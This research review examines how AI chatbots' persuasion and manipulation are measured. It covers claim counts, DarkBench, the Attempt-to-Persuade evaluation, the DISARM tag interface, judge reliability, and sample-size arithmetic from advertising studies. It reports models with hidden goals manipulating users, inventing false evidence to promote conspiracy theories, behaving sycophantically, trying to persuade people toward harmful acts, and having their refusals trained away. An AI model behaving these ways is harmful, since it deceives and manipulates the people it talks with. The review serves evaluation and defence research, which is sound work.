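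The researchers then cut the AI's messages from about 290 words to about 55 and made it wait around a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Participants also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by roughly half as much.

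Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of that number, so going from 10 claims to 20 helped about as much as going from 20 to 40. The 89% describes group averages, which smooth out most of the differences between individuals, so nobody could use a count of claims to predict with the same accuracy whether a particular person will change her mind.

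Besides changing its claims, slowing the AI gave participants shorter messages to read and more time to think of objections, and either could have made them harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. They say they can't tell why more claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular person. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them.

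The last possibility would make it harder to distinguish persuading with facts from manipulation. If people are impressed by the sheer number of claims, a chatbot that gives them a great many statistics is exploiting a mental shortcut, as manipulation does, even though no reply contains a guilt trip or a false deadline.

### Claims that are false

Fact-checkable claims can be false. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and about 13 points less accurate.

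The false claims could be part of what persuades people, or a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. However, the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of the effect of lying. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, which also suggests that the false claims are a by-product. Participants could barely tell the two kinds of claim apart, and their sense that the other side had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

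Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied conspiracy theories, a subject on which the truth should have had an advantage. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. These changes were not significantly different in size. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions.

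In the first study, participants rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as more collaborative than the one that debunked them. They also thought its arguments were stronger and more of its information was new to them, and they rated the two models as equally unbiased. They didn't experience the promotion as pressure. About a quarter of the promoting model's main factual claims were false. Invented evidence is manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, but Akbulut and colleagues' list of cues includes false promises and not false statistics, so a count based on that list would miss the invented evidence.

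Telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments made it much less effective at promoting the theory. Belief rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the same model without the instruction, while debunking worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't try to promote the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points on average. When it did try, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. On these figures, refusals account for roughly two-fifths of the lost effect, and weaker arguments for the rest.

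So a model that keeps to the truth can still mislead people, for example by selecting suspicious-looking facts and leaving out the context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores, the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as it did overall.

In their last study, Costello and colleagues compared four newer models with their normal safeguards. The instructions gave each model permission to invent evidence.

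| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried to | Share of claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Among the three models that usually went along with the request, models with a smaller share of false claims had a larger effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Grok's intervals overlap with those of the other two. But the table suggests that counting lies can mislead in the same way as counting guilt trips.

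Checking whether the model tried to promote the theory at all did work well here as a simple measure of behaviour. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief in it fell. Counting manipulative moves may therefore be better for identifying which models attempt manipulation than for ranking those that do.

The size of the effect also depended on what was measured. The researchers asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Debunking changed these posts a great deal. Promotion changed them much less, even when it had changed what people privately believed, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public. A test that measured only posts would therefore have made the conspiracy-promoting models look much less persuasive than a test that measured beliefs.

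### Persuading people to give money

Most of this evidence about facts concerns opinions, and there is less about actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were unrelated, and conversations full of information did less to get people to take political action. Their 2026 paper therefore includes a separate experiment on donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser, or with a chatbot about something non-political, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

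Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. We can't tell how much those facts contributed, because the researchers didn't compare this AI with one that used another approach or with a slowed-down version.

The participants' ratings suggest that the AI persuaded people with more than facts. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods in the questionnaire. The largest difference was for helping people form a specific plan to act, followed by commitment escalation, in which small agreements lead to larger ones. The AI also scored higher on making people anticipate regret, which can come close to a guilt trip. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the ratings reflect how people saw the conversation,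 and that people who were convinced may have rated everything higher. If the ratings are even partly right, tactics could matter more for a quick decision about money than for an opinion about policy.

The effects faded. Among participants recontacted five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

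### Showing users the tactics

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment in which some users could see the tactics as they happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) adapted the agent from Shen and colleagues' study, ran it on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and always gave it a harmful hidden goal. About half of the 488 participants chatted with it in the ordinary way. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupts after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tags each reply that contains a tactic. Users can open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic, how it may work on them and which hidden goal it may serve.

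Participants moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. After allowing for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points, with an interval from 7.9 to 16.3. The 15.3 figure may exaggerate the agent's effect, because the software offered people topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again. That applies equally to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap.

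The tactics may have caused most of the persuasion. If a false deadline affects no one, pointing it out shouldn't protect anyone. A user who sees a tag under an appeal to fear can ignore that sentence and judge the rest of the advice on its merits. If DISARM worked this way, the tactics would account for much of the 15.3 points, and counting them would make more sense than the other experiments suggest.

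But DISARM may instead have made people distrust everything the agent told them. Participants who used it rated the agent much lower out of 7 than other participants did for good intentions (3.5 against 5.0) and ethics (2.8 against 4.6). They also thought its advice was less accurate (3.8 against 4.9). They still rated the agent as fairly capable (4.1 against 5.1), so they seem to have doubted its motives more than its ability. Some of the distrust spread to other systems. After the researchers had told both groups about the manipulation, belief that AI assistants in general have users' interests at heart had fallen clearly among DISARM users and hardly at all among the rest.

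The interface also revealed the hidden goal, which gives people a good reason to discount advice whether or not it contains any tactics. A customer who learns that an adviser earns commission on a fund will probably take the recommendation less seriously, even if it is polite and factual. Sabour and colleagues' results suggest that an agent with a hidden goal can do harm without a list of tactics, and disclosing the goal would protect people from that agent too.

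Other features of the experiment make the gap harder to interpret. The agent was instructed to back off when a participant resisted, so if the notice made people resist more, part of the protection came from the agent becoming gentler. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds just after an interface had labelled it manipulative. DISARM users disputed what the agent told them in 28% of their messages, challenged its motives in only 5%, and showed no resistance in 41%. But Smith and colleagues classified only these users' messages, so we don't know whether the other participants argued any less.

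Distrust probably explains much of the effect, given how widely the ratings fell, although some of it could come from people recognising particular tactics. Smith and colleagues note that they tested the tags, explanations and summary together, so they can't say which of them protected people.

A follow-up could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to an ordinary chat, a general warning, correct tags, or the same number of tags on harmless sentences. No one would be told the hidden goal. If the general warning worked as well as the correct tags, distrust would be the simpler explanation. If correct tags protected people much better than misplaced ones, recognising the tactics would have to matter. The misplaced tags would also let researchers measure how much good advice people reject when it is wrongly tagged as manipulative.

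## How reliably manipulative moves can be counted

People often disagree about which sentences are manipulative, and without some agreement, correct labels can't be told from wrong ones. Every count of manipulative cues has this problem. If the labels are often wrong, manipulative tactics could persuade people quite well without the count showing it.

### From a prompt to a rate

Dark patterns are design tricks that steer users against their own intentions, such as a fake countdown on a shopping website. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models for six chatbot versions of these tricks, without human participants. Each test uses a prompt designed to elicit one of the tricks. In one prompt, a user asks the chatbot to talk every day because it seems friendly. Meta's Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted to chat every day. A second language model, the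 judge, read each prompt and reply and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot was trying to foster a sense of friendship. The rate is the share of replies that got a yes, which was 97% for Llama 3 70B on prompts of this kind.

The other five patterns are favouring the developer's own products (brand bias), bending the truth to agree with the user (sycophancy), posing as a person (anthropomorphisation), changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it (sneaking), and producing harmful content. Harmful content counts towards the total even when it doesn't manipulate the user. Across 660 prompts and 14 models, the average rate of dark patterns was 48%. Because Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to elicit them, this rate is weak evidence of how often dark patterns turn up in ordinary conversations.

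In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) count whether a model tries to persuade at all, which is a broader measure than counting manipulative moves. Their Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation, developed at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, covers 600 topics, ranging from harmless opinions to joining the terrorist group ISIS. The tested model is told to persuade a user, played by another model, whose belief in the claim starts at 20 or below on a 100-point scale. The two exchange messages for three rounds. A judge decides whether each message tried to persuade the user, regardless of whether it worked, and a further model identifies refusals, so each reply is classed as an attempt, a refusal or neither. A calm and honest argument counts as an attempt, so the evaluation shows which positions a model will argue for but not which tactics it uses.

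### Disagreement about the labels

Akbulut and colleagues checked the judge in the Google DeepMind experiment on two sets of replies. In the first set, outside experts had labelled clear examples with and without each cue, and the judge was right on 94.8% of them. The second set contained replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, including many borderline cases and no obviously innocent ones. Two people labelled each of these replies, and the judge's accuracy against their labels was 57.3%, when random guessing would give about 50%.

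Borderline cases are hard to label partly because the labels depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a danger is exaggerated. Suppose a chatbot writes that millions of people could lose their health insurance under a proposal. Whether someone sees this as a relevant fact or an appeal to fear depends on whether they believe the forecast. Clearer instructions to the judge can't resolve a disagreement about the forecast.

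Akbulut and colleagues also had experts label a small number of the borderline replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the agreement that raters would reach by luck:

*α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)*

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. If two raters each flag half of the replies, they would disagree on 50% by chance. If they actually disagree on 10%, alpha is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8, which is roughly what researchers who classify texts aim for. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, which in this example would mean disagreeing on 42.5% of the replies. It was −0.046 between the experts and lay raters, slightly worse than chance.

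Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge applies a more stable, though conservative, definition of a cue than lay raters do. But 0.15 is also very low, and with so few replies the gap between the two figures could be due to chance.

The same figures probably make the judge look worse than it is on ordinary replies. Alpha tends to be low when nearly everything belongs in one category. If two raters each flag 90 of 100 replies, they would be expected to disagree on 18 by chance, so disagreeing on 16 gives an alpha of only 0.11, even though they agree on 84. This may have happened here, because the borderline set had no obvious negatives. The judge also seems to raise few false alarms, since it flagged hardly any replies in simulated conversations where Gemini had no hidden goal.

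The DarkBench results show how much can depend on the choice of judge. Three models labelled the same 9,240 replies:

| Average rate of each pattern | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judge: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| False friendship (user retention) | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Sneaking | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| Anthropomorphisation | 18% | 40% | 35% |
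| Brand bias | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| All six | 32% | 43% | 48% |

The headline figure of 48% matches GPT-4o's labels, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels would have given 32%. The judges' labels roughly agree on harmful content and differ most on sneaking and false friendship, probably because those categories require judging how much rewording or warmth is too much. Comparisons with human labels show a similar pattern. Cohen's kappa, a measure much like alpha, was at least 0.90 for harmful content with every judge but below 0.50 for brand bias.

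Yet the three judges put the 14 models in almost the same order, with the four Claude models lowest each time. A developer could therefore use any of these judges to compare models on this test. But a limit such as "no more than 40%" would mean little unless it also specified the judge.

Attempts to persuade seem easier to label than particular tactics. In a sample that left out refusals and included many unusual cases, GPT-4o as judge matched the majority view of three researchers on 84% of messages, with a kappa of 0.66. The researchers agreed with one another at 0.57 on a similar measure. Kowal and colleagues also had five judges label the same conversations to measure how often GPT-4o attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics, and the results ranged from 56% to 65%.

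Grading the strength of an attempt went much worse. Kowal and colleagues told a model how hard to push and asked the judge to infer the level from the text. When GPT-4o was the persuader, the judge was right 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three and 2% with a hundred. The persuader may be partly responsible, since a model told to push at strength 37 may write much the same thing as one told to push at 45. Either way, it is hard to replace a simple count with a measure that gives forceful attempts more weight.

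### What noisy labels do to a correlation

Random errors in either measure pull a correlation towards zero. The standard formula is:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the count × reliability of the outcome measure)*

Reliability here is the share of a measure's variation that reflects real differences instead of error. Suppose, for illustration, that the true correlation between manipulative cues and belief change is 0.5 and the measure of belief change has a reliability of 0.8. The next table shows what a researcher would observe.

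| Reliability of the count | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the count has a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The cues would really account for 25% of the variation in belief change, but the data would show 4%. In a study of 80 conversations, a correlation of 0.2 isn't statistically significant, so the researcher might well report that tactics made no difference.

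The alphas from the Google DeepMind study can't be used directly in this formula, because they come from a few deliberately difficult replies, and the count is probably more reliable over all conversations. Still, the formula weakens some of the evidence against tactics, because the correlations that Akbulut and colleagues found for individual cues, and those for the detectors that Shen and colleagues tested, are probably closer to zero than the true correlations.

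But random labelling errors can't explain all the results. They shrink a correlation without normally reversing it, so they don't easily explain why appeals to fear and guilt went with less belief change. They also don't explain why the instruction to manipulate had so little effect on beliefs about public policy, because that comparison relies on random assignment and not on how individual replies were labelled. Random mislabelling also tends to make two groups' cue rates look more alike than they are, so the real increase in cues may have been larger than the measured increase.

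The formula also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome. In the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation, the judge also sees the user's messages. Such a judge might flag an AI message more readily when the user sounds convinced, which could make the observed correlation too high.

### Rankings that change with the task

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* found that the ranking of models changes from task to task, so even with perfect labels, one count wouldn't represent a model's behaviour everywhere. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding put six models through 13,590 scenarios and scored them with fixed rules, so an inconsistent judge can't explain the changes in ranking. In one setting, two models divide 100 tokens and can lie about how much they value them. In others, the model plays a seller who answers questions about a product, a villager who pays into a shared pool, a debater who argues for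 a falsehood in front of AI jurors, or a committee member who secretly favours one candidate.

The researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of these five settings when the instructions allowed it. They then compared the rankings in pairs, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. The average over the ten pairs was 0.055. Four pairs were negative, and none was above 0.55. (A sixth setting, in which the model sorts emails and has a hidden reason to bury some of them, served as a later test and isn't part of the average.)

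Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved very differently depending on its role. As a villager, it kept nearly all its tokens out of the shared pool, and as a committee member, it rated its secret favourite 19.7 points above comparable candidates on a 20-point scale. But as a seller, it gave misleading or false answers to only 19% of the buyer's questions.

The average correlation of 0.055 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only six models and the settings measure different things. With six models, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The villager's score mostly measures selfishness, while the debater's measures how far AI jurors change their minds, which is closer to efficacy than to a count of tactics. Low correlations between these scores therefore don't prove that a model's use of a tactic such as guilt trips varies from task to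 task.

Rankings also change from one pattern to another within DarkBench. Of the 14 models, Mistral 7B had the lowest rate of brand bias (1%) and the highest rate of sycophancy (32%), so its overall rank depends heavily on which patterns the researchers chose to include.

A count can also change a great deal when the model and the topics stay the same. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation on three models from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on about 90% of clearly harmful topics when set to a low level of reasoning, and on about 25% when set to a high level. The wording of the request mattered less. Gemini still made an attempt on 75% of the topics after the researchers removed one sentence calling the exercise a research study and another telling the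 model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

### Simulated users

No real person takes part in DarkBench or the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation, so their results may not carry over to real conversations. In the Google DeepMind experiment, for example, Gemini used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated users as with real people.

One possible reason is that some simulated users had instructions to challenge the chatbot's suggestions, which probably gave it more occasions to apply pressure than a typical paid participant would. The chatbot's instructions could also be part of the explanation, since Akbulut and colleagues note that they could prompt the model to behave more aggressively in simulations than would have been acceptable with people.

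The choice of simulated user may also matter. GPT-4o refused to argue for 28% of clearly harmful topics when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. But there were only 100 such topics, so chance could explain much of the difference.

### Manipulation without a listed cue

Most of Gemini's replies to real people contained none of the eight cues, even under explicit steering. Gemini had a hidden goal throughout, so the Attempt-to-Persuade judge would probably have counted most of these replies as attempts.

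Some of them could have misled people by leaving things out. In Akbulut and colleagues' control group, a participant whose cards promoted the steadier fund saw three points in its favour, including that it spreads money over 500 companies, and three against the technology fund, including that many of its companies lose money. She did not see the card about the steadier fund's slow growth. A chatbot that made only these six points would give a lopsided picture, but a judge looking for guilt trips and false deadlines would probably find nothing to flag. The judge would also miss a false statistic that was stated fluently.

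Researchers can catch omissions only if they have a record of what the model should have disclosed. In the sales setting of *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, that record is a product sheet listing true features and known defects. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions, and fixed rules classify each answer as accurate, misleading or false. The rules agreed with human labels on all 30 answers checked. This method suits an invented product, but nobody could write a complete list of the relevant facts about Medicaid.

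A list of tactics also reflects its makers' guesses about what chatbots do. Kran and colleagues left fake urgency, fake scarcity and "confirmshaming" (making people feel bad about saying no) out of DarkBench, largely because they thought chatbots rarely used them. But appeals to guilt were among the three most common cues in the Google DeepMind experiment, where the model had something to promote. DarkBench would miss a chatbot that behaved well in friendly conversation but appealed to guilt when a company told it to sell something.

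### Attempts and refusals

Counts are much more reliable when they only record whether a model attempts something, complies with a request or refuses. In Kowal and colleagues' 2026 tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade the user on clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did at its low reasoning setting. Labelling errors couldn't plausibly explain a gap that large. In the earlier study, changing the judge moved GPT-4o's attempt rate by at most 17 percentage points.

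Counting attempts at persuasion can reveal gaps that other safety tests miss. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with harmful acts, but when asked to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 of 100 cases. No experiment could ethically measure how well such attempts work, because it would have to test how many people a chatbot can talk into violence.

A low count applies only to the model version and topics that researchers tested. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused just 15–20% of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control. Further training can also remove a model's safeguards. GPT-4o originally refused between 9% and 39% of requests, depending on the type of harm. After Kowal and colleagues trained it not to refuse, it refused no more than 2% for any type.

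Repeating the count on each new version can show whether safeguards are improving. Kowal, Timm and colleagues wrote in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) that after FAR.AI reported its results to Google, a later version of Gemini 2.5 complied with requests to argue for extreme positions at least 50 percentage points less often. A few months later, Gemini 3 Pro was complying with almost every request again.

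## What advertising experiments show about small effects

Measuring how far people's beliefs move avoids disputes over which sentences are manipulative, but people change their minds for many reasons besides the chatbot. Random assignment spreads those reasons only roughly evenly across the groups, and in a small study the remaining imbalance can easily exceed the effect of a few extra guilt trips. Advertisers know this problem well, because an advertisement usually has a tiny effect on purchases, which depend mostly on other things.

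Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total and typically reached more than a million people each. The experiments randomly assigned who could see the ads, and the researchers could link each person's exposure to their later purchases or sign-ups. Most people who study persuasion have worse conditions than these. Yet the median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval 100 points wide, a campaign with an estimated return of 10% could have done anything from losing 40% of its cost to earning 60%.

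### Why a profitable campaign is hard to detect

In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), Lewis and Rao work through a typical campaign, using median figures from the 19 retail experiments. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of its sales revenue as gross profit. The ads must bring in an extra 28 cents of sales per person to break even. A 25% return requires 35 cents, because half of that is 17.5 cents, a quarter more than the ads cost.

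The average person spends $7 at the retailer during the two weeks of the campaign, so 35 cents is a 5% increase, which sounds easy to spot. But customers buy infrequently and spend a lot when they do. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values spread around the average, is $75, more than ten times the average itself. The share of the variation in spending that the ads explain is

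*R² = ¼ × (0.35 ÷ 75)² = 0.0000054*

or about 5 parts in a million. This is a successful campaign, and yet knowing whether someone saw the ads is almost useless for predicting what she spent.

An ad can be profitable with such a small effect because ads are cheap. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale brings in $30 of profit, it pays for itself when it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. Small effects can also matter for a chatbot that talks with millions of people. If extra manipulative cues strengthened the beliefs of 1 more person in 100, that would be 100,000 more people over ten million conversations, and an ordinary study would probably miss the effect.

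With 2 million people split evenly between seeing the ads and not seeing them, the retailer would have about a 95% chance of detecting that the campaign had an effect. With 200,000 people, the chance falls to 26%. It is harder to tell whether the campaign was worth the money. Lewis and Rao found that 10 of the 25 real experiments could reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect. Only three could distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, and the most precise experiment would have needed seven times as many people to do so.

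Even the largest audience in American advertising might be too small to show whether an advertisement was profitable. Gordon, Jerath and colleagues (2020), in *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets*, compare a price to a hammer and advertising to "a feather in a strong wind". Lewis and Rao imagine a Super Bowl commercial that a television network could show to a random half of 100 million viewers. A company would need about $2 billion in annual revenue to afford it comfortably. But if its revenue were more than about $3.5 billion and its margin were 50%, its ordinary sales would vary too much for it to tell a 10% return from none.

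### The sample size rule

The arithmetic behind these figures also applies to experiments with chatbots. Suppose there are *n* people in each of two groups, and the outcome has variance σ², the square of its standard deviation. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, the difference between the two group averages would vary from one repetition to the next. The standard deviation of those differences is the standard error:

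*standard error = √(2σ² ÷ n)*

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of the repetitions would fall short of that line, and the study would have a statistical power of only 50%. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the line:

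*difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2σ² ÷ n)*

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives the rule:

*n per group = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ difference²*

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, apply the sample-size rule to an imaginary trial of watermelon extract for high blood pressure. Blood pressure in their example has a standard deviation of 10 units, and detecting a reduction of 7 units requires 33 people per group. Detecting a reduction of 3.5 units would require about 130. The rule divides by the square of the difference, so halving the effect quadruples the sample, and an effect a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many people.

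For the retailer, the rule gives these figures:

| What the retailer wants to know | Difference in sales per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Did a campaign with a 25% return have any effect? | 35 cents | 720,000 |
| Did a campaign with a 25% return do better than break even? | 7 cents | 18 million |
| Did a campaign with a 5% return do better than break even? | 1.4 cents | 450 million |

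The last row calls for more people than live in the United States.

### What the public policy comparison could have missed

In the public policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the share of strengthened beliefs was 1.1 percentage points higher with the instructions to manipulate (371 of 660 eligible participants) than without them (377 of 684). Since each participant either had a strengthened belief or did not, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who did, and the standard error follows from the counts:

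*√(0.562 × 0.438 ÷ 660 + 0.551 × 0.449 ÷ 684) = 0.027*

The standard error is 2.7 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +6 points. The extra cues might have made the chatbot slightly less persuasive, or they might have strengthened the beliefs of 6 more people in every 100. A 6-point gain would matter a good deal, since the chatbot without those instructions beat the cards by only about 8 points. The uncertainty is larger for flipped beliefs, where the difference was about 3 points, with an interval from roughly −3 to more than +9.

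The sample size rule shows how little the study could find out about small differences:

| True difference in the share with strengthened beliefs | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 2 points | 9,700 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 8.3 points (the observed gap between the cards and the chatbot without instructions to manipulate) | 570 |

Each group had about 670 eligible people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7.6 points. If the true difference was 1 point, the chance of detecting it was about 7%, compared with a 5% chance of getting a significant result by luck if the two chatbots were identical.

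Only about 56% of participants could be scored for a strengthened belief, so getting 39,000 scorable people in each of the two groups would mean recruiting nearly 140,000 in total. Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments in 2025, which were very large for this field, had 76,977 participants.

So the experiment showed that the chatbot persuades better than the cards, but it had too few people to show that extra cues add nothing.

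The experiment did have enough data to count against a simple proportional relationship. Suppose cues caused the whole 8-point advantage over the cards, and persuasion rose in proportion to their number. The instruction to manipulate multiplied the share of replies with a cue by 3.4, so it should have added about 20 points. The share of people who met at least one cue rose by a smaller factor, a little over 2, but even that should have added about 10 points. Both figures are well above the top of the interval. This is only a rough check, because the 8-point advantage is uncertain, but a small benefit from extra cues fits the data much better than a large one.

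Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In the policy comparison, a difference had to be at least 5.3 points to be significant. If the true difference was 1 point, any significant estimate in favour of manipulation would have been more than five times the true size. The same problem could affect the finance studies, where explicit steering had a significant advantage of about 7 points on strengthened beliefs and the threshold was about 5.4 before any correction for multiple tests. That advantage may well be real but somewhat overestimated. The 14-point gap for flipped beliefs in health is less vulnerable because it was far above the threshold.

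### Where advertising is a poor comparison

Chatbot researchers can tell whether a conversation works at all much more easily than advertisers can tell whether an ad does. Ratings from 0 to 100 can't vary the way spending does, because they are capped at 100. Their standard deviation can't be much above 50 and is usually well below that. A conversation also has a much larger effect than a banner ad, since the person reads several replies on one subject and can raise objections.

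If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and the conversation moves them by 10, the rule gives about 100 people per group, compared with 720,000 for the retailer's profitable campaign.

Most of this advantage disappears when researchers compare two persuasive chatbots with each other. Detecting a 2-point difference between them on the same scale would take about 2,500 people per group, and a 1-point difference about 9,800. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in research on teaching. Training usually beats no training by about 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations, but two kinds of training often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3. Testing whether manipulative cues add to a chatbot's persuasiveness also means comparing two persuasive chatbots.

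Studies of rare actions have almost exactly the same problem as the advertisers. For a yes-or-no action, the standard deviation divided by the average is √((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*), where *p* is the share of people who take the action. About 15% of participants donated in the policy studies, which gives a ratio of 2.4. If only 1% of people take the action, the ratio is 10, the same as for the retailers' sales. If 1% of users would send money to a scam anyway, and a manipulative chatbot raised that to 1.1%, a study would need about 163,000 people per group to detect the change. The most serious harms are probably rare too, so the outcomes that are easiest to measure may not be the most important.

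Delay also makes effects harder to detect. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. If opinions varied as much at the end as at the start, detecting the later effect would take about 46 times as many people as detecting the initial one. For advertising, Lewis and Rao show that adding another week of sales data makes an effect harder to detect if that week's effect is less than half the average of the earlier weeks.

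### Getting more from each participant

Researchers can reduce the noise by measuring people before the experiment starts. Someone who rates a policy at 80 beforehand will probably rate it high afterwards whatever the chatbot does, and adjusting for the first rating leaves less unexplained variation. In the advertising experiments, past sales were the best such predictor and removed up to 40% of the variance. Opinions are probably more stable than shopping, so starting ratings may remove more. But removing half the variance only helps as much as doubling the sample, which isn't enough for a study that needs fifty times as many people.

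The yes-or-no scoring in the Google DeepMind experiment, however, increases the number of people needed because it ignores how far each person moved. If the movements follow a bell curve and the cut-off is near the middle, analysing how far people moved would reduce the number needed per group from 39,000 to about 25,000.

Researchers could also make the two conditions more different. One of the most precise advertising experiments spent 39 cents per person, far more than most of the others, so the effect it had to detect was larger. A chatbot study could compare a version that never uses manipulative cues with one that uses them in nearly every reply. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of cues, a contrast four times as large would need a sixteenth as many participants. But heavy pressure may put people off where light pressure would have worked, so the result might not apply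 to the levels users normally encounter.

Effects are easier to detect on an outcome that responds more readily, but they can overstate the effect on the outcome that matters. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments on Google's advertising network, with an average of 4 million users each. Ads significantly increased visits to the advertiser's website in 195 of the 347 experiments that recorded them. They significantly increased conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted, in only 53 of 184. When visits rose by 10%, conversions typically rose by only about 5%, because the extra visitors were less likely to buy than the usual ones. A chatbot's effect on beliefs could overstate its effect on behaviour in the same way.

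### Pooling studies

By combining the results of all 184 experiments, Johnson and colleagues could be confident that display ads increase conversions in general, even though most of the experiments were inconclusive on their own. If none of the ads had worked, about 5 experiments would have shown a significant rise by chance, but 53 did. The median increase was 8%.

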